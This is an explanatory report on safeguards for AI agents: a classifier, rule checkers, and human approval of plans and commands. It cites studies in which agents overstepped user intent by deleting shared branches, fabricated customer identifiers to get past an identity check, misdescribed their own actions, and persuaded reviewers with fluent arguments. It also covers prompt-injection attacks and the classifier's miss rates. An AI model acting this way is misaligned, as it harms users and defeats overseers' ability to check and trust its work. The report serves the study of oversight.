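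The classifier works from more than twenty written rules, which users can change. They cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, using code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and interfering with other people's work. Its instructions are to judge actions by their real effects, so if the agent puts a command in a script, the classifier assesses what the script does.

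In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. It would probably block the deletion of the director's spreadsheets for similar reasons.

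The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents because they can include instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

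The classifier also lacked some facts about where a command would take effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes additions that provide them. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public or private, using information supplied to it, since the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier gets a list of what is unsaved.

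Some actions are never allowed in this mode. The main example is sending code or passwords to an outside service. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

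Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one false alarm, and each false alarm usually leads to one retry. The classifier also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

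| Rules | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 67% of 114 | 37% of 76 |
| ActPlane, same test | 25% of 114 | 24% of 76 |
| AgentSpec rules written by a language model, on risky code | About 13% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, on real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues chose difficult cases and counted a violation as missed if the agent didn't correct it after a rule fired, whereas most of Anthropic's 10,000 actions were probably easy to recognise as harmless.

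In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

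Later tests were more favourable. In one, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic ran or paid for these tests of its own product, though Apollo kept some of its attacks secret until the final round.

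The classifier can assess a command that nobody foresaw, which AgentSpec's rules can't do. But it lacks the certainty of a flight-rule checker, whose decisions an engineer can trace to a particular line. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns of its own fixed rules that determinism "is not the same as correctness", and that passing tests doesn't make a set of rules complete.

### When a rule stops the agent

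Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that checks on customer-service agents stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. After a block, the agents recovered only about 5 to 21 per cent of the time.

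Similar small, hand-written checks raised both task success and safety in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) but had no significant effect in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty grade to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two narrow studies.

Part of the difference may come from what the agent is told after a block. When ActPlane's message explained what was wrong, for instance that the tests had to run first, the agent went on to comply after 97.7 per cent of detected violations. With a bare refusal, the figure was 31.4 per cent. Explanations may help less in customer service, where the policy sometimes leaves no permitted way to give customers what they want.

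Rules can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on simulated office tasks in which attackers planted instructions in the material the agent read. In a chat workspace, one rule had no effect at first because it checked for an input that the tools didn't have. After they fixed it, the agent could write only to recipients the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

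The rules hurt performance on ordinary tasks because many of them required the agent to find out whom to contact by reading. In a banking test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rules blocked the payment because an attacker's account number could reach the agent in the same way. People use open-ended agents partly because they can find such details themselves, and a rule that stops attackers from exploiting this also stops the agent from doing it for the user.

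### Tasks that can be closed

Customer service over a fixed set of tools can clearly be closed, if somebody tests the rules before relying on them. A workflow whose steps are all known beforehand can be closed too. Dantas and colleagues describe a program that checks such workflows in under a second. It found structural defects in 27 per cent of the 18 workflows it examined, and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. A program like this can't check steps that an agent makes up during a task. The verified systems in the review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, but a long programming task can involve hundreds.

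A task can also be closed at its output, as JPL did with Claude's routes and Replit did by separating development databases from live ones. This would suit the charity's move to a new database. The agent could try anything on a copy and hand over one script. A program would run that script on a second copy, then compare each donor's gifts with the originals.

Giving the agent fewer tools makes its work on the director's folder less open-ended. If it can only move files into a holding folder, every plan is a list of files, and a program can check that nothing leaves the project. The program still can't tell which spreadsheet matters, but the director may recognise it in the list, and she can get it back if she later notices it's missing. However, the agent can no longer merge or rename files for her.

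Some tasks can't be limited to a list of actions written in advance without defeating their purpose. If the charity's website goes down and nobody knows why, each step depends on what the last one turned up, so nobody can list the right actions before finding the fault. For work like this, a classifier protects better than fixed rules because it can assess commands that nobody listed. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

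## What people catch when they approve an agent's plans and actions

Advice to review high-stakes changes yourself is useful only if reviewers notice the faults in them. The mission records don't show how often reviewers do this, because they mostly leave out the faults that reviewers caught. Experimenters who know where the faults are can count the ones reviewers catch and miss, and several researchers have now done this with people supervising language models.

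### Letting people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online did six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The tasks were simulated, so no money moved. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into an action. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the actions as they happened, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

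The researchers picked three jobs where the assistant's plan was sound and three where it was faulty. They scored every plan from 1 to 5, before and after editing.

| Job | Plan score as written | Average score after people could edit | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, editing only | Correct results, editing and correcting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 13% |
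| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 56% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. The assistant had put the request's two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction would not happen. Some people fixed this by splitting the step, but most didn't.

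All three sound plans got worse on average, partly because a plan that starts with full marks can only lose them when someone changes it. But some changes also led to wrong results in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who could only edit. The request was odd (cancel Thursday's 7:30 alarm and change it to eight in the evening), and some people may have edited the plan into something they found more sensible.

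Across the six jobs, the group that could edit plans and correct actions did about as well as the group that could do neither. Editing made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Averaging the paper's figures for the two groups that couldn't edit, people distrusted about 13 per cent of both the flawed and the sound plans, so they picked out the flawed ones no better than chance. This comparison slightly understates their judgment, because the credit card plan counted as flawed even though the assistant usually completed the job, so trusting it was reasonable. But the currency plan failed every time for people who couldn't edit it, and at most a fifth of them distrusted it.

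The trip to Japan went wrong for a different reason. The plan was sound, but during execution the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so nobody could have caught the error by reading the plan. People who could correct the actions got 22 or 23 per cent of these trips right, compared with 6 per cent for people who had no involvement. The rover teams had a second chance to catch this kind of error, because they inspected the commands after approving the schedule.

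GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models write far better plans, but those plans may not be easier to review. If nearly every plan is sound, reviewers have more good plans to damage with needless edits, and the few remaining faults may be harder to see.

### Plans that people can check step by step

People did better on a puzzle with fixed rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Each person judged eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional planning program whose plans were always correct. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

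People correctly judged 76 per cent of the basic language-model planner's plans, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. The conventional planner's plans were all correct, but people rejected about one in eight of them.

This puzzle is a closed domain, so a patient reader can follow the robot from room to room and notice that it tries to pick up a ball that isn't there. That is probably why these reviewers could tell good plans from bad ones while the people planning trips and payments couldn't, though it's hard to be sure with such a small study and such different tasks.

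Another version of the planner came with explanations, which raised people's accuracy to 88 per cent. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each stated whether the plan was right and, if not, which step failed. People still got about one in eight wrong after reading this. The result is good evidence for giving reviewers the output of a reliable checker, but it is little evidence about the explanations a model writes for its own plans, which can be as mistaken as the plans.

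In the last version, people chose a line of the plan and the model rewrote everything after it. Accuracy was 69 per cent, and trust was somewhat higher than with the basic planner, though neither difference was statistically reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who ask for a revision may assume that it fixed the plan. The rovers' tactical planners got to know a plan by changing it, but here the model did the rewriting, so users could take part without learning much about the plan.

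One possible remedy is to make reviewers think harder before they approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans for writing jobs, such as summarising a news article, and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. People judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones.

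Before giving their final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. Participants asked about an assumption accepted flawed work less often than those asked the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from participants asked no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption group was less accurate than the group asked no question. The benefit of such questions is therefore unproven. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

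### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic published the largest set of figures on single actions in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Even a careful reviewer would approve most prompts, because most are for routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

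Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have avoided approval prompts by switching the checks off at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

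Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands that the classifier let through would have stopped six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The classifier missed 116 commands, and at their overall rate the testers would have caught about 16 of them. Those commands may have been harder for the testers too, in which case the two checks did not fail independently. With only six catches, chance could also explain part of the gap between six and 16.

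Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing of their own if a folder was destroyed. People looking after their own files would probably read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. These differences seem unlikely to account for a gap between 14 and 89 per cent, but the human figure could be quite different for an experienced developer working on a live system.

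Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let 11 per cent through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests against planted instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to anything they could use to do much harm.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit is the natural explanation, but some of the drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

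### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for instance, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

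These figures come from people's own projects, so they avoid the main weakness of the experiment. But they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. If, to use invented rates, it flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse.

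Users also had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Everyday actions in plain language

People can do much better than 14 per cent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study done without funding from any AI company or employer. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

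People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people allowed and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds of the unrequested actions.

Several things probably helped them do better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a coding agent typically shows a command. Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so violations were common, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The participants were also judging familiar matters that required no training, such as whether to let strangers learn from a public post that they were travelling.

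Yan tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven unrequested ones. The group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so having fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful.

Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected. Yan added some later recruits to this group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the difference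 from the group that reviewed every action was large.

The charity's director is somewhere between these participants and Anthropic's testers. She would notice if her agent offered to email donors about a campaign she had never heard of. She might well approve a command that deletes the old database, because she can't tell from the command that it's the only copy.

Coding tools often show users uninformative approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

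### Whether overseeing wears people out

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns against treating their repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. The same caution applies to companies that use approval rates to decide how much freedom to give an agent.

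Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People supervising an agent usually have their own work to finish, and the agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them. They therefore fall back on quick judgements, such as accepting a plan because it reads well. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills sharp, so over months they become less able to recognise a mistake.

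Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine handles more of the work, its operator gets less practice for the rare occasions when it fails. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training would reward agents for confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careful review even harder.

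The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment and the interviews support the claim that attention fades during a session, and a break might restore it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't document a case in which this has happened to an agent.

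One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents ask users to authorise actions rather than evaluate results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form good habits. The second point fits the experience of the rover planners, who learned only over time which of their software's estimates to trust.

Rover drivers have reviewed each other's plans for two decades without obvious fatigue. This may be partly because they also wrote plans and commands themselves. Future drivers who mostly approve routes drawn by a model may therefore tire more easily.

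Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and send reviewers who miss them for a break or retraining. It could rotate people between tasks, occasionally have them do the work unaided, or make them record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want reviewers who don't gain from approving. They admit that tracking reviewers' performance is workplace surveillance. Most of these measures also need an organisation of some size. The charity's director, for example, has nobody to rotate with.

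### Fewer, larger approvals

If constant prompts wear people out, an agent could ask for approval less often and cover more work each time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that plans and displays of file changes give a reviewer the most information, while the typical prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the least.

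Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents and 3 per cent of its permission prompts, so they evidently don't click through plans the way they do permission prompts.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught fault, though. The director might reject a good plan because she wants the move to happen at the weekend. Often a plan first shows the user how the agent has understood a vague request, and the user rejects it to clarify what they want. Such rejections are useful, but they don't show that users would notice a missing backup. Anthropic hasn't published a test with faults planted in plans, and the people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study distrusted good and bad plans equally often.

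Yan's results also suggest that prompting reviewers less often doesn't automatically make them more attentive, although an 11-minute study is too short to show much fatigue. When each approval covers more, the reviewer can also miss more. The rover teams approved large plans, but they spent hours on each and cut plans down when there was too much to check.

Suppose the director has ten minutes for supervision. If she spreads them over 60 prompts, each gets ten seconds. She would do better to spend six minutes on the plan, two on the command that switches over the website, and two on the command that deletes the old copy. This works only if something else, such as a sandbox or a classifier, handles the other 58 commands.

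### Specialists and everyone else

Among users of agents, experienced developers are the closest counterpart to the rover specialists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in the summer of 2025, 12 from one large technology company. These developers put much of their effort into the start of a job, when they drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found developers concentrating on planning. They wrote down what the agent should not attempt, and some had several agents draft plans so that disagreements would expose weak assumptions.

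This resembles the way the tactical planners built a plan in small, understandable pieces. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent once it began work. Several assumed the agent had done what the plan described, and judged the result partly by how good the plan looked. Rover teams had less need to do this, because they inspected the same commands that the rover received. One developer did read and approve every line of code for serious projects. Another said that because the agent had written the code, their understanding of it was "very surface level".

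People's own knowledge makes a large difference to how well they judge a model's answers, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. When participants saw only the answer, they judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time on problems they said they could solve at once. On problems they couldn't solve, they were right 47 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The first figure rests on few cases, but the gap is large.

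Most users lack the expertise to judge much of what they delegate, which is often why they delegate it. The rover teams also had several specialists review each plan, and one of them usually knew something the planner didn't. A lay user reviews the agent's plan alone, and the agent is often their only source of information about it.

### When the agent argues for its own plan

Tactical planners could be wrong when they defended a plan, but their colleagues could question them and check the answers against what they knew. A language model can write a fluent defence of any plan, including a bad one. Palod and colleagues tested how such defences affect people by showing each group the same kind of answer with different accompanying material.

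| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and the model's reasoning persuade people without informing them. This is roughly right for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more for the right ones. It fits the full reasoning less well, because that raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. But people who found the reasoning helpful accepted 87 per cent of the answers, when only half of all the answers in the study were right.

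Showing people arguments on both sides worked best, because they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. With about 100 judgements behind each figure, a fall from 54 to 47 per cent could easily be chance. It would be easy to try this with plans by having an agent list the strongest reasons to reject its plan beside the reasons to accept it. None of these studies tested that, and exam answers, unlike plans, have a single correct result.

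The persuasion also extends to subjects people understand. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gathered 3,000 human ratings of 200 commonsense questions and answers, and reports that model-written arguments shifted people's sense of what was plausible, even towards implausible conclusions.

An agent's account of its actions can also be wrong. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent described. Users often overlooked early mistakes because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors when shown the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, but the paper leaves open whether that confidence leads to worse decisions.

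The rover drivers' walkthrough was better in this respect. The drivers watched an animation that software generated from the commands, so they could see what the rover would do even if a planner had described the drive incorrectly.
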